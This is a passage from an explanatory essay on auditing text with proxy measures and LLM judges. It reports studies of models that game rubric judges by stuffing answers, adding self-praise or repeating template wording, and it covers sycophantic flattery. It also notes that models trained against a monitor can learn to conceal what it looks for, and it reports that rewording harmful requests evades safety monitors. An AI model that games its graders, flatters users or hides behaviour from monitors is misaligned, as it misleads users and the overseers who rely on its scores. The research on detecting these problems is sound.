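Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues saw. In *Rubric Dropout*, they trained the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every twenty steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model's answers to a separate set of difficult health questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600. The training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger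 judge's score fell much further, from 67.5% to about 46%.

If a judge always scored answers too high, that alone could not make one curve fall while the other rose. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might have changed as the answers changed. But they also found that the answers became more repetitive and template-like, which makes gaming the more likely explanation.

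Their remedy is to ignore a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single criterion earns points every time. With about half of the criteria dropped, the stronger judge's average score late in the science run was 57.4%, compared with 50.4% without the remedy. This slowed the gaming but did not stop it, since the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, rather than 21.5.

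Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that using a better judge in training also reduces gaming. They trained one set of models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit and calculated what share all three members of a panel of frontier models rejected.

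| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of the medical criteria, which an auditor might have accepted. The share of new credits that were undeserved rose from 39% to 65% late in the medical run. The judge may have become easier to fool, or the model may have run out of real improvements, which would also raise that share. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

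The stronger judge solved only part of the problem. The panel preferred the medical model trained with that judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. LLM judges usually favour longer answers, so their preference for the original model's shorter answers is fairly persuasive.

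Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics themselves encouraged this. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, while less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. After training, answers met 42.5% of the first kind of criterion, up from 27.6%, but a slightly smaller share of the second kind. This is stuffing on a large scale, because an answer that lists every plausible symptom and adds several disclaimers can meet many criteria without helping the patient. The evidence is correlational, since the team did not train a model on rebalanced rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing such defects before training.

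A model's wording can adapt to a judge even if its weights never change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a project in which an automatic optimiser kept rewriting a model's instructions to raise its score. The resulting instructions put a block of terms the judge rewarded in front of every explanation. The block added no meaning, but the score went up.

### A hidden bonus for particular words

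In ordinary training, researchers cannot easily tell which of a judge's quirks a model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added a known quirk in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One LLM judge scored each response against a rubric, and a second added half a point if the response contained a chosen feature, such as specific words or praise for itself. The four-billion-parameter model in training had no information about the bonus.

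The team ran this test with four features on two kinds of task, instruction following and health questions. In six of the eight runs, the feature spread through the high-scoring responses and the total score diverged from the rubric score. The table shows when this began and how often the model could produce each feature when asked.

| Rewarded feature | Onset, instruction following | Onset, health questions | Success when asked |
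|---|---|---|---|
| Specific words | step 116 | step 91 | 100% |
| Blessing phrases | not seen | step 68 | 99% |
| Self-praise | step 478 | step 460 | 95% |
| A set format | step 301 | not seen | 66% |

Features that were already more common in good answers early in training tended to spread sooner. The bonus for self-praise took much longer to have an effect, probably because self-praise mostly appeared in worse answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that in the two runs without gaming, the feature was too rare for training to pick up in the time available. These explanations are plausible but not firmly established, because they are based on one model and six successful runs.

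The gaming also hurt the model's real ability. On a separate instruction-following test, the model scored 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training without a bonus. After training with the bonus for specific words, it scored 27.3, which is lower than before training. On health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 44.4 after training with the bonus for specific words, so the bonus reduced the benefit of training but didn't eliminate it.

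### Removing a phrase and removing the flattery

Developers can also train a model to drop a habit that annoys users, such as telling them "You're absolutely right" when they are wrong. If training penalized each use of the phrase, its count would probably fall quickly. But the penalty would not distinguish a response that politely corrected the user from one that gave in with "You're right to push back on that".

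"You're absolutely right" also combines agreement with praise, which *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats as separate behaviours. It defines sycophantic agreement as repeating a user's false claim despite answering a neutral question correctly, and sycophantic praise as exaggerated flattery of the user, whether or not the user is right. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) also notes that a model can do either without the other, and finds that most sycophantic praise exaggerates the quality of users' contributions. A chatbot could therefore stop using the phrase and still call a hopeless business plan promising.

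To find out whether flattery has declined, developers have to measure what the responses do. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined 37,657 conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance. Its classifier looked at whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2026). None of these has a fixed wording that a phrase count could catch. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

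Anthropic says the findings shaped the training of two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It then gave these models real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, and the newer models were significantly less sycophantic. This selection somewhat favours the newer models, because even an earlier version would not repeat every sycophantic answer on a second try.

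The result suggests that training can reduce flattery itself, but it does not show that removing a phrase would reduce it, because Anthropic did not test that separately. If developers use the same classifier to guide training and grade the trained model, they also need people to rate a sample of the new responses. Otherwise they cannot tell whether the model has become franker or only better at producing responses that the classifier scores as frank.

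### Measures kept out of training

Researchers at several laboratories avoid this problem by keeping at least one measure out of training. At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues used the large reward model to label data and check results, but never optimised the language model against it directly. At Scale AI, both rubric studies used their strongest judges only for evaluation. At DeepMind, Welbl and colleagues filtered outputs with a separate classifier so that Perspective would not both filter the outputs and evaluate them, although they had already used Perspective to filter the training data.

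A further reason for the practice is that models trained against a monitor can come to conceal what it looks for.

Cost often leads to the same arrangement. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost twenty times as much per word as the training judge, so they could afford it only for periodic checks. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper warning sign that needs no outside judge. They show the model the rubric, collect its answers, and calculate how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end.

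A separate judge can share the training judge's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues trained one model on instruction following with a bonus for self-praise and another without a bonus. The model trained with the bonus scored lower on the instruction-following test (23.7 versus 33.3) but higher on Arena-Hard (10.5 versus 8.5), where another LLM judge compares answers in pairs. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge happened to reward the same habits.

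Repeated use also weakens the separation. A developer who trains twenty versions and releases the one with the best reserved score is selecting on that score, much as Gao and colleagues did when they picked the best of n responses. This selection is far weaker than thousands of training steps, but the released version's score will still tend to overstate its performance.

### How models differ from people who game a score

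People usually need some knowledge of a rule to game it. Managers can read the finance word list, and police officers can compare their past speech with the grades it received. During training, a model can learn to game a rule from its scores alone, so keeping a word list secret offers little protection if the list also produces the training signal. If the list isn't used in training, secrecy works better for models than for people, unless training rewards the same wording for another reason.

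The incentives also differ. An officer may want a good grade, but also wants to get home safely and may care how the driver feels. Reinforcement learning optimizes only the score and any penalties the developer adds. If those leave out honesty or brevity, as the medical rubrics largely did, training does nothing to protect those qualities.

Rewording takes people effort and carries risk. A company that disguises bad news may face a lawsuit, and a cashier has to remember to say "please" hundreds of times a day. Whether a model learns to reword depends mainly on whether it already produces the rewarded wording often enough for training to reinforce it. Specific words are easy to reinforce and a strict format is harder, but once the model has learned a habit, repeating it in millions of conversations takes no extra effort.

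Gaming is easier to undo in a model than in people, however. Yang and colleagues could have stopped training at step 240 or gone back to the version they had then. A police department cannot make its officers forget how the scoring works once they have learned to pad their explanations.

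## How the auditor's own choices move the result

Auditors can also change a score by choosing a different word list, cut-off, model or prompt. Some might do this on purpose to get the result they want. Many more probably do it by accident, because they pick one reasonable option and never test the others.

### Word lists and cut-offs

For some kinds of text, researchers can choose from dozens of measures. In *Which Text Matters*, Feldkircher, Prostmaier and colleagues (2026) tested which of 45 indicators of the language used at 224 European Central Bank press conferences tracked professional forecasters' inflation expectations. Five of the indicators measured tone or policy stance in the scripted statement that opens each conference. The statistical model kept two of these, a score designed for the bank's own statements and a general-purpose lexicon called Syuzhet. It dropped FinBERT and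 Loughran and McDonald's word list, although both were designed for financial text.

The finance list may still measure tone well, because the model drops any indicator that adds nothing to the others, and forecasters may respond to things other than tone. But researchers usually pick one indicator in advance, and someone who picked the finance list might have concluded that the bank's tone was unrelated to expectations. Feldkircher and colleagues say their own conclusions would have depended heavily on which indicator they had picked.

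The auditor's choice of cut-off can matter just as much. Suppose a classifier scores 100 replies from each of two chatbots for toxicity. Chatbot A has eight replies above 0.5 and one above 0.8, while chatbot B has five above 0.5 and three above 0.8. A looks more toxic at a cut-off of 0.5, but B does at 0.8. An auditor who tries both cut-offs and reports only one can choose which chatbot looks more toxic.

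### Eighteen models and 199 prompts

Using a language model to label text adds many more choices. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of these choices by redoing the labelling for 37 tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto leans left or right on the economy. They used 18 models and 199 prompts, five to seven per task, and collected 13 million labels.

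The team then tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic sentences than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they checked whether the same statistical test led to the same conclusion on the model's labels as on human labels.

GPT-4o did best of the 18 models. Where the human labels showed no significant difference, its labels still produced one 26.3% of the time. Where the human labels did show a difference, its labels missed it 31.7% of the time and reversed it 4.3% of the time. The study's overall risk of a wrong conclusion is the average of the two situations:

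(26.3% + (31.7% + 4.3%)) / 2 ≈ 31%

For the smallest models, the risk was about 50%, hardly better than the 53% that came from assigning labels at random.

Those figures are averages over reasonable prompts, so they describe honest mistakes. Someone who wanted a particular answer could get a wrong result much more often by choosing the model and prompt to suit it. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. For hypotheses with a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%.

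The number of attempts accounts for part of this. Baumann and colleagues had at least 90 combinations of model and prompt for each hypothesis, and with that many attempts a fluke is likely. But when they allowed only the seven best models, they could still produce a false difference in 69.7% of cases.

The term "LLM hacking" is modeled on "p-hacking", in which researchers try different analyses of the same data until one gives a significant result. In LLM hacking, the analysis stays the same, but the data change depending on which labels the researcher chooses. A reviewer who checks the statistics will find nothing wrong, because the selection happened when the labels were chosen.

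The 31% is partly due to fragile borderline findings. A result that moves from p = 0.049 to p = 0.051 counts as a wrong conclusion, and a second group of human annotators would probably change some of those results too. But wrong conclusions were also common when the result was far from the threshold. The researchers had removed items on which human annotators disagreed, which made the labelling easier than it would be in most audits.

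Accurate labels reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion but did not remove it. In one task, some labels with an F1 score of 93% still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Even a few errors can create or hide a difference between two groups if most of the errors are in one group.

Prompts that were more detailed or included worked examples were only slightly safer on average. These two choices accounted for less than 1% of the variation that the team's regression explained, and the regression explained only about 15% of the total variation. No prompt style was therefore a reliable safeguard, but changing the prompt can still change a particular result a lot.

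*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) includes an example with 280 tweets about abortion, 67.5% of which opposed it according to human labels. Mistral labeled 37.1% as opposed when the prompt stressed safety and fairness, and 53.9% when the prompt asked for brief reasoning first. A researcher could easily justify either prompt, but the choice determines whether opposition looks like a minority or majority view.

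### The right rate from the wrong tweets

In another of Kotte's tests, the model Zephyr labelled 500 tweets, of which 43.0% were hate speech according to the human labels. Zephyr's estimate was also exactly 43.0%. Yet it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones. Those rates imply the following counts:

| | Tagged hateful | Tagged harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
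| Hateful tweets | 147 | 68 | 215 |
| Harmless tweets | 68 | 217 | 285 |
| Total | 215 | 285 | 500 |

Zephyr missed 68 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 68 harmless ones, so the total came out right. A platform that used these tags to suspend accounts would have been wrong in nearly a third of cases. The formula for the measured rate gives the same result, with a recall of 0.684 and a false positive rate of 0.239:

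0.684 × 0.43 + 0.239 × 0.57 = 0.294 + 0.136 = 0.430

As with the reassurance lexicon, the mistakes cancel at only one true rate, which here is about 43% hateful posts. Suppose an auditor takes the perfect match as proof that Zephyr works and uses it on 500 posts from a forum where only 10% are hateful. If the error rates stay the same, Zephyr will miss about 16 of the 50 hateful posts and wrongly flag about 108 of the 450 harmless ones. It will flag 142 posts in all, for a measured rate of 28%, nearly three times the true rate.

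The score would understate change over time, just as it understates differences between groups. If better moderation cut the share of hate speech from 43% to 21.5%, the measured rate would fall only to about 33%.

The choice of model also made a large difference. With the same prompt on the same 500 tweets, Mistral put the share of hate speech at 75.2% and Qwen at 70.6%, because both flagged more than half of the harmless tweets. Zephyr's errors changed with the task. When it labelled offensive language, it missed 72.9% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3.1% of the others, so checking its hate speech labels would not have revealed how badly it undercounted offensive language.

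Kotte tested only three models, each with seven billion parameters, and stronger models may well make fewer mistakes. But when a measure wrongly counts some cases and misses others, the errors can cancel, and an auditor cannot tell from the total alone whether they have.

### Telling the model what the score is for

Auditors sometimes explain the purpose of a task to get better labels. Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) found in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* that this can bias the labels. They gave GPT-4o-mini transcripts of earnings calls by companies in the S&P 500, a US share index, and had it score each company's business sentiment from −1 to 1 for 2022 to 2024. They used two prompts, which were identical except that one included a sentence saying the score would later help to predict the company's monthly share return.

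Each month, the team ranked the companies by score and compared the returns of the top fifth with those of the bottom fifth. A larger gap means the scores predicted returns better.

| Period | Monthly gap, purpose not mentioned | Monthly gap, purpose mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2023 | 1.07 points | 1.55 points |
| From October 2023 | 2.24 points | 2.27 points |

The model's training data end in October 2023. If the extra sentence had made the model better at extracting sentiment from the transcripts, the improvement should have continued after that date. It appeared only in earlier months, so the scores probably reflected some knowledge of how the companies later performed.

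The period after the cutoff lasted only 15 months, so a small advantage could have gone unnoticed. But in a separate regression, the advantage was significantly smaller after the cutoff than before it. The team found the same pattern when the model scored how much competition companies faced and the prompt mentioned predicting earnings.

A prompt can also reveal the purpose by accident. Cao and colleagues replaced the extra sentence with a short opening exchange about whether sentiment scores predict share returns, and this had nearly the same effect as stating the purpose. Explicitly telling the model to avoid hindsight weakened the bias but did not remove it. Pre-registration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before they see the results, would not help, because the bias can arise in a single planned run.

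An audit of conduct could have a similar problem. Suppose an auditor asks a model to rate officers' courtesy and mentions that the ratings will be used to judge whether a training course worked. If the transcripts include dates, the model could give higher ratings to stops made after the course. The study did not test this, and its results come from cases where the training data covered the outcomes. But the model does not need to know what the ratings are for, so the auditor can leave the purpose out.

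### Ten answers from one model

An auditor who distrusts a single judgement from a model may ask it the same question ten times and take the majority. This works well if the ten judgements are independent. Zhang and Martinez tested that assumption with seven open models in the 2026 revision of *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. Each model judged whether 250 answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times per answer under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 judgements.

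The models mostly repeated themselves, whether they were right or wrong. On a set of 150 answers, about half of them correct, the correlation between two judgements of the same answer (ρ) ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. This is the correlation left after allowing for whether the answer was correct. A formula from survey sampling converts N correlated judgements into an equivalent number of independent ones:

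effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)·ρ)

If the correlation between repeated judgements, ρ, is 0.8, ten judgements are equivalent to 10 / 8.2, or about 1.22, independent ones. Twenty are equivalent to 1.23, and no number of repeats can be equivalent to more than 1/ρ, or 1.25. Across the models and prompts, ten judgements were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. An auditor who treated them as ten independent judgements would typically report a margin of error almost three times too small.

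The correlation is a bigger problem when an auditor has no human labels and estimates a judge's error rates from the repeated judgements alone. The standard method is a latent class model, which infers the error rates from how often the judgements of each item agree. The usual form of this model assumes that the judgements of an item are independent given its true label.

Suppose a judge assesses each of 100 wrong answers ten times, accepting 30 of them every time and rejecting the other 70 every time. Its false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is 30%. If its judgements were independent, the judge would accept a wrong answer all ten times in only about six cases per million. The method therefore treats the 30 as correct answers and estimates that the judge almost never makes mistakes.

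Zhang and Martinez found this kind of failure throughout their data. They applied the method in 42 settings, covering every combination of model, prompt and question set. Its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate should have contained the value from the human labels in about 40 settings, but none did. The method also underestimated the total error rate in all 42.

A version that allows for the correlation did much better on the balanced set, where its intervals contained the human-label value in about 90% of settings. But its intervals were about twelve times as wide as the standard method's, spanning 53 percentage points on average. The ten judgements therefore provided much less information about the judge's errors than the standard method's narrow intervals implied.

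The largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters, so bigger commercial models might repeat their mistakes less often. Among the models studied, though, the correlation was not clearly related to model size.

### Testing a labeller on the examples that shaped it

Auditors can make human labels less useful by using the same ones to improve a measure and to test it. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) studied whether disabling small parts of a language model makes it less biased. The study asked the model to choose between two social groups, for example by saying whether men or women are more trustworthy. A rule-based labeller tagged the response as unfair if the model picked a group and fair if it declined.

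The labeller matched the human labels on 95 of the first 100 responses. After Alam adjusted its rules, it matched all 100. The paper notes that this second figure is optimistic because the rules had been fitted to the same responses. The human annotator could also see the labeller's tags, which may have made agreement more likely from the start.

Alam later labelled a fresh sample of 120 responses without seeing the tags. A newer version of the labeller, with some extra rules, matched Alam's labels 86.7% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the previous version. The newer version also tagged 3 of 25 fair responses (12%) as unfair, a kind of error the first check had not found. The fresh sample covered a second model and many more experimental conditions, so harder material may explain some of the drop.

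In another check, the extra rules were right only 71% to 83% of the time, depending on the rule. Alam published those figures and left the rules unchanged, because revising them to fit that sample would have repeated the original mistake.

The result also depended on how the study counted responses that the labeller could not classify. In one test on 100 questions, the unaltered model gave 98 unfair responses and two fair ones. After Alam disabled some randomly chosen parts, it gave 80 unfair responses, still two fair ones, and 18 that the labeller could not classify. Many of the changed responses were garbled. Leaving out the 18 gives an unfairness rate of 97.6%, close to the original 98%. Counting them as "not unfair" gives 80%, which makes damage to the model look like a large reduction in bias. Alam acknowledges making this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis.

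## Audit designs that still work when the measure is known

A published word list or a familiar classifier can stay useful if the auditor keeps checking it against evidence that rewording cannot easily change, usually human judgement of new material.

### A fresh random sample in every period

The simplest design, which needs no software, is for the auditor to draw a new random sample each month or quarter and have people label it for what the audit is meant to measure, such as whether a reply dismissed a resident's complaint. Avoiding some words or stuffing in others does not change the estimate unless it also fools the labellers.

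The auditor has to sample from all items, regardless of whether the measure flagged them. An auditor who checks only flagged items can estimate the measure's precision but will miss true cases that go unflagged because of avoidance.

The cost depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a true rate p and n labels, the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

At a true rate of 10%, 400 labels give a margin of about ±2.9 points, and 1,000 labels give about ±1.9. Detecting a change takes more labels, because the estimates for both periods have sampling error. If the rate falls from 10% to 7%, the margin on the difference is ±3.9 points with 400 labels per period, so the fall could be chance. With 1,000 labels per period, the margin is ±2.4 points, slightly smaller than the 3-point fall.

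Human labels are also noisy. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest estimates how often users see content that breaks its rules. On two policies, the majority vote of three reviewers scored 3.4 and 2.7 F1 points higher than a single reviewer. Raters' standards can also drift, so it helps to mix old items in with new ones and hide the dates.

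The design fails if the sample leaves out the worst conduct. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the chance of a missing label depends on what the label would have been, even an analysis that uses only human labels is biased. Officers who mute their cameras before insulting someone cause this bias, and labeling more of the recorded speech won't remove it.

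### Many machine tags and a few human labels

An auditor who can collect only 400 human labels but needs a narrower margin of error than they give can combine them with machine tags. Suppose a phrase list tags 6% of a chatbot's 20,000 responses as refusals. People label a random 400 of the responses and find 40 refusals. The list tagged 22 of those 40, plus two responses that weren't refusals, so it tagged 24 of the 400.

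The adjusted count, which inverts the formula for the measured rate, uses a recall of 0.55 (22 of 40) and a false positive rate of 0.0056 (2 of 360):

(0.06 − 0.0056) / (0.55 − 0.0056) = 0.10

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a different correction. It starts with the tag rate for all the responses and adds the average error in the labelled ones:

0.06 + (40 − 24) / 400 = 0.10

Both methods estimate a refusal rate of 10%, as do the 400 human labels alone, but the margin of error is ±2.9 points for the labels alone, ±3.2 for the adjusted count and ±2.2 for prediction-powered inference. Although the phrase list misses nearly half of all refusals, combining it with the 400 labels through prediction-powered inference is as precise as using about 730 labels alone. The adjusted count is less precise than the 400 labels alone because it uses them only to estimate the list's error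 rates and ignores the direct estimate of the refusal rate that they provide.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out when the adjusted count is more precise than human labels alone. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on cases and non-cases has to be right about 85% of the time if the true rate is 50%, and about 93% of the time if it is 10%. These thresholds apply even if the machine tags are free and unlimited. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task for the judge.

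Other tests also found wide intervals. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, the adjusted count's intervals were too wide to be much use. A refined form of prediction-powered inference did better, but its 90% intervals still averaged 27 to 30 points wide. Einwiller and colleagues carried their judges' errors through the adjusted count and estimated that one model gave authoritarian answers to 20% of open questions, with an interval from 8.5% to 42.2%. For another model, the interval ran from 33% to 100%. These intervals reflect real uncertainty, and readers given only the corrected percentages would not see how little the audit had established.

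The refined form comes from *PPI++* (2023), which lets the data decide how much weight the tags get:

estimate = human rate in the labelled sample + λ · (tag rate overall − tag rate in the labelled sample)

When λ is 1, the estimate is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and when λ is 0, it uses only the human labels. As gaming makes the tags less informative, λ moves towards 0, and the auditor loses precision but still gets a usable answer. The adjusted count, by contrast, divides by a number that approaches zero. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) offers formulas and software for calculating in advance how many human labels an audit needs, given the number of machine tags.

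Many audits are meant to explain a rate as well as estimate it, for example by testing whether officers' respect varies with the driver's age. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) shows how badly such tests can go wrong. In its simulation, machine labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

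Their remedy, design-based supervised learning, gives each item a corrected label:

corrected label = g + (R / π) · (Y − g)

Here g is a model's prediction of the item's human label, based on its machine tag and other information, and Y is the human label itself. R is 1 if a person labelled the item and 0 if not, and π is the item's chance of being chosen for labelling. The auditor then runs the usual regression on the corrected labels. To avoid overfitting, the method never uses an item's own human label to train the model that predicts it. Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets and found low bias and confidence intervals with about the right coverage.

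An auditor can label flagged and unflagged stops at different rates, as long as both rates are known and above zero. Labelling 20% of flagged stops and 2% of the rest, for example, finds more true cases for the same money. But each error among the unflagged stops then counts fifty times, so a few errors can change the result substantially.

| Method | Estimate of the true rate | What has to hold |
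|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | Share of labelled items that are cases | The labelled items are a random sample of the material being audited |
| Adjusted count | (m − f) / (r − f) | Recall and false positive rate are the same in the labelled items and the rest |
| Prediction-powered inference | m + average of (human label − tag) | The average error is the same in the labelled items and the rest |
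| Design-based supervised learning | Average of the corrected labels | Every item had a known, non-zero chance of human labelling |

### Error rates from the same period and group

All the conditions in the table hold if the auditor draws the labelled items at random from the material under audit. They can fail when someone reuses old labels to save money.

Suppose the 400 labels date from last year, and the chatbot now refuses half of all requests in the same mix of wordings as before. The phrase list tags 27.8% of the new responses. The adjusted count still gives the correct rate, 50%, because recall and the false positive rate haven't changed. Prediction-powered inference adds last year's average error of four points and gives 32%. Lee and colleagues prefer the adjusted count because test material often has a different true rate from the labelled set.

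That advantage disappears under gaming, because gaming changes recall and the false positive rate. Both corrections then fail if they use old labels, as in the invented city whose staff learned to avoid the listed phrases. An auditor who expects gaming therefore needs new labels in every period, and prediction-powered inference is usually the better way to use them.

Labels from a different group can be just as misleading. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers. Its recall minus its false positive rate was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

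| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | – |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Adjusted count, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Adjusted count, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting the comparison with shared error rates made it worse than leaving it uncorrected, and the interval did not reveal the problem. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ got the direction of the difference right, though it overstated the lead.

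Comparing the judge's error rates between models would have exposed the problem in biology, but it was less helpful in mathematics. There the two models were almost equally accurate, and the judge's error rates did not differ significantly between them. Yet the count adjusted with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Finding no significant difference in error rates is therefore not enough to justify sharing them, particularly when the models are close in accuracy.

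All of these corrections have two practical limits. First, Song and colleagues warn against "double-dipping", or training a classifier on the same labels that later correct it. The classifier looks more accurate on items it was trained on than on others, so the confidence intervals come out too narrow. Second, the auditor needs complete human labels for some of the units in the analysis. Gautheron and colleagues could not use prediction-powered inference on their day-long recordings because nobody could annotate a whole one. An employer auditing headset audio would do better to sample single customer encounters than whole shifts.

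### Pinterest's daily measurement of rare violations

Pinterest's system has run every day for over a year, according to Dobi and colleagues, all of whom work there. It estimates the share of views that went to content breaking a given policy, so a post that a million people saw counts for more than one that nobody saw. Each day it works as follows:

1. Software draws a random sample of posts. Posts with many views, or with a high risk score from Pinterest's safety classifiers, have a better chance of selection.
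2. A language model labels each sampled post against the written policy.
3. The calculation gives a post less weight the more its risk score raised its chance of selection, which cancels out the tilt towards risky posts.
4. People label a random part of the same sample to check the language model's error rates.

Favouring risky posts raised the share of violations in the sample 6 to 11 times on three policies. The risk score affects only which posts the system examines, not how it labels them. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk score much less accurate in a simulation, the estimate stayed unbiased, but its interval became 63% wider. Users who learned to fool the risk score would therefore make the estimate less precise without lowering it. Fooling the language model that assigns the labels would lower the estimate, and only the human checks could reveal that.

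The system's hardest problem is that violations are rare. If one view in a thousand breaks a policy and the labeller wrongly flags one harmless view in a thousand, about half of its flags are wrong, even if it catches every violation. With a recall of 90%, the measured violation rate is 90% too high. Better recall would not fix this, which is why Pinterest tunes its prompts mainly to reduce false positives.

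Correcting for such a small false positive rate requires people to check many posts. If they check 400 harmless posts and find no false flags, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, more than seven times the rate of violations in this example. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless posts with no false flags. Estimating the violation rate from human labels alone also takes a large sample. A random sample of 1,000 views would contain one violation on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none.

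Pinterest normally shows the uncorrected rate on its internal dashboards. It applies the adjusted count when the false positive rate exceeds roughly a tenth of the measured rate, or when the labeller's bias approaches the smallest change the system is meant to detect. If the rate suddenly jumps, the language model relabels the same posts, and policy experts review the flagged posts that affect the estimate most before anyone accepts the rise as real.

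Pinterest's design is persuasive, but outsiders cannot check how well it works because the company keeps the actual violation rates confidential. The design also needs between 10,000 and 100,000 machine labels per policy per day, plus staff to write policies, review prompts and settle disputed cases. A small regulator could use the same sampling method, but probably not at this scale.

### Changing the wording and keeping the content

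Repeated sampling reveals gaming after it has happened, while a rewording test can show beforehand how easily a measure could be gamed. The auditor rewrites real items without changing their meaning and counts how often the tag changes. The auditor should also test versions that keep the familiar phrases but remove the substance. If the tag changes in the first case but not in the second, the measure is responding to the wording.

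*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) applied the first kind of test to classifiers that screen requests to chatbots. The study rewrote 647 harmful requests in versions that varied in how openly they stated the aim. LLM judges and two human annotators checked that the intent had not changed. All seven monitors in the main test flagged fewer requests when the wording was less explicit. The chatbot also answered more of these requests, so the monitors were weakest where they were most needed. Combining two monitors helped little because they tended to miss the same requests.

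Karne then retrained one classifier on reworded harmful requests. The classifier's recall on new harmful requests that the chatbot would answer rose from 24% to 98%. But it also flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording, up from 0.6%. Its training data had included indirect wording only in harmful examples, so it had learned to flag the style itself.

An ordinary validation sample would have missed this. On harmless requests in their original wording, the retrained classifier's false positive rate was 0.7%, half its previous rate. An auditor who checked only those requests would have reported an improvement on both measures.

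Adding reworded harmless requests to the training data cut the false alarms on indirect wording to 1.1%, and recall remained high at 89%. The classifier still flagged 9% of harmless questions that contain an alarming word, such as those about killing a computer process, compared with 0.4% before any retraining. A further round of matched examples roughly halved that figure but lowered recall somewhat on other tests. The experiments covered a classifier protecting one chatbot and used only single messages in English, so the exact trade-off will differ elsewhere. The lesson for auditors is to test a repaired measure on harmless text in the same style as the text it used to miss.

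Rewording tests take fairly little work, because people only have to judge whether two versions mean the same thing. But that judgement can be difficult. Karne's annotators agreed that the intent stayed the same but were less consistent about which of the two plainer versions was blunter. The test also covers only the rewordings the auditor thought of.

The test makes little sense for words that are part of the conduct being measured. Removing "thank you" from a cashier's greeting changes how the cashier treated the customer, so a lower score for courtesy may be correct.

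### A second measure, and outcomes outside the text

An auditor can also keep a second measure that the audited party never sees. Suppose a restaurant chain shows managers a count of polite words, and separately has people rate 400 random customer visits each quarter. The share of visits that pass on the word count rises from 40% to 65%, while the share that raters call attentive rises by one point, with a margin of error of seven points. If the word count's error rates had stayed the same, the share of attentive visits would have had to rise by at least 25 points, so those error rates have almost certainly changed.

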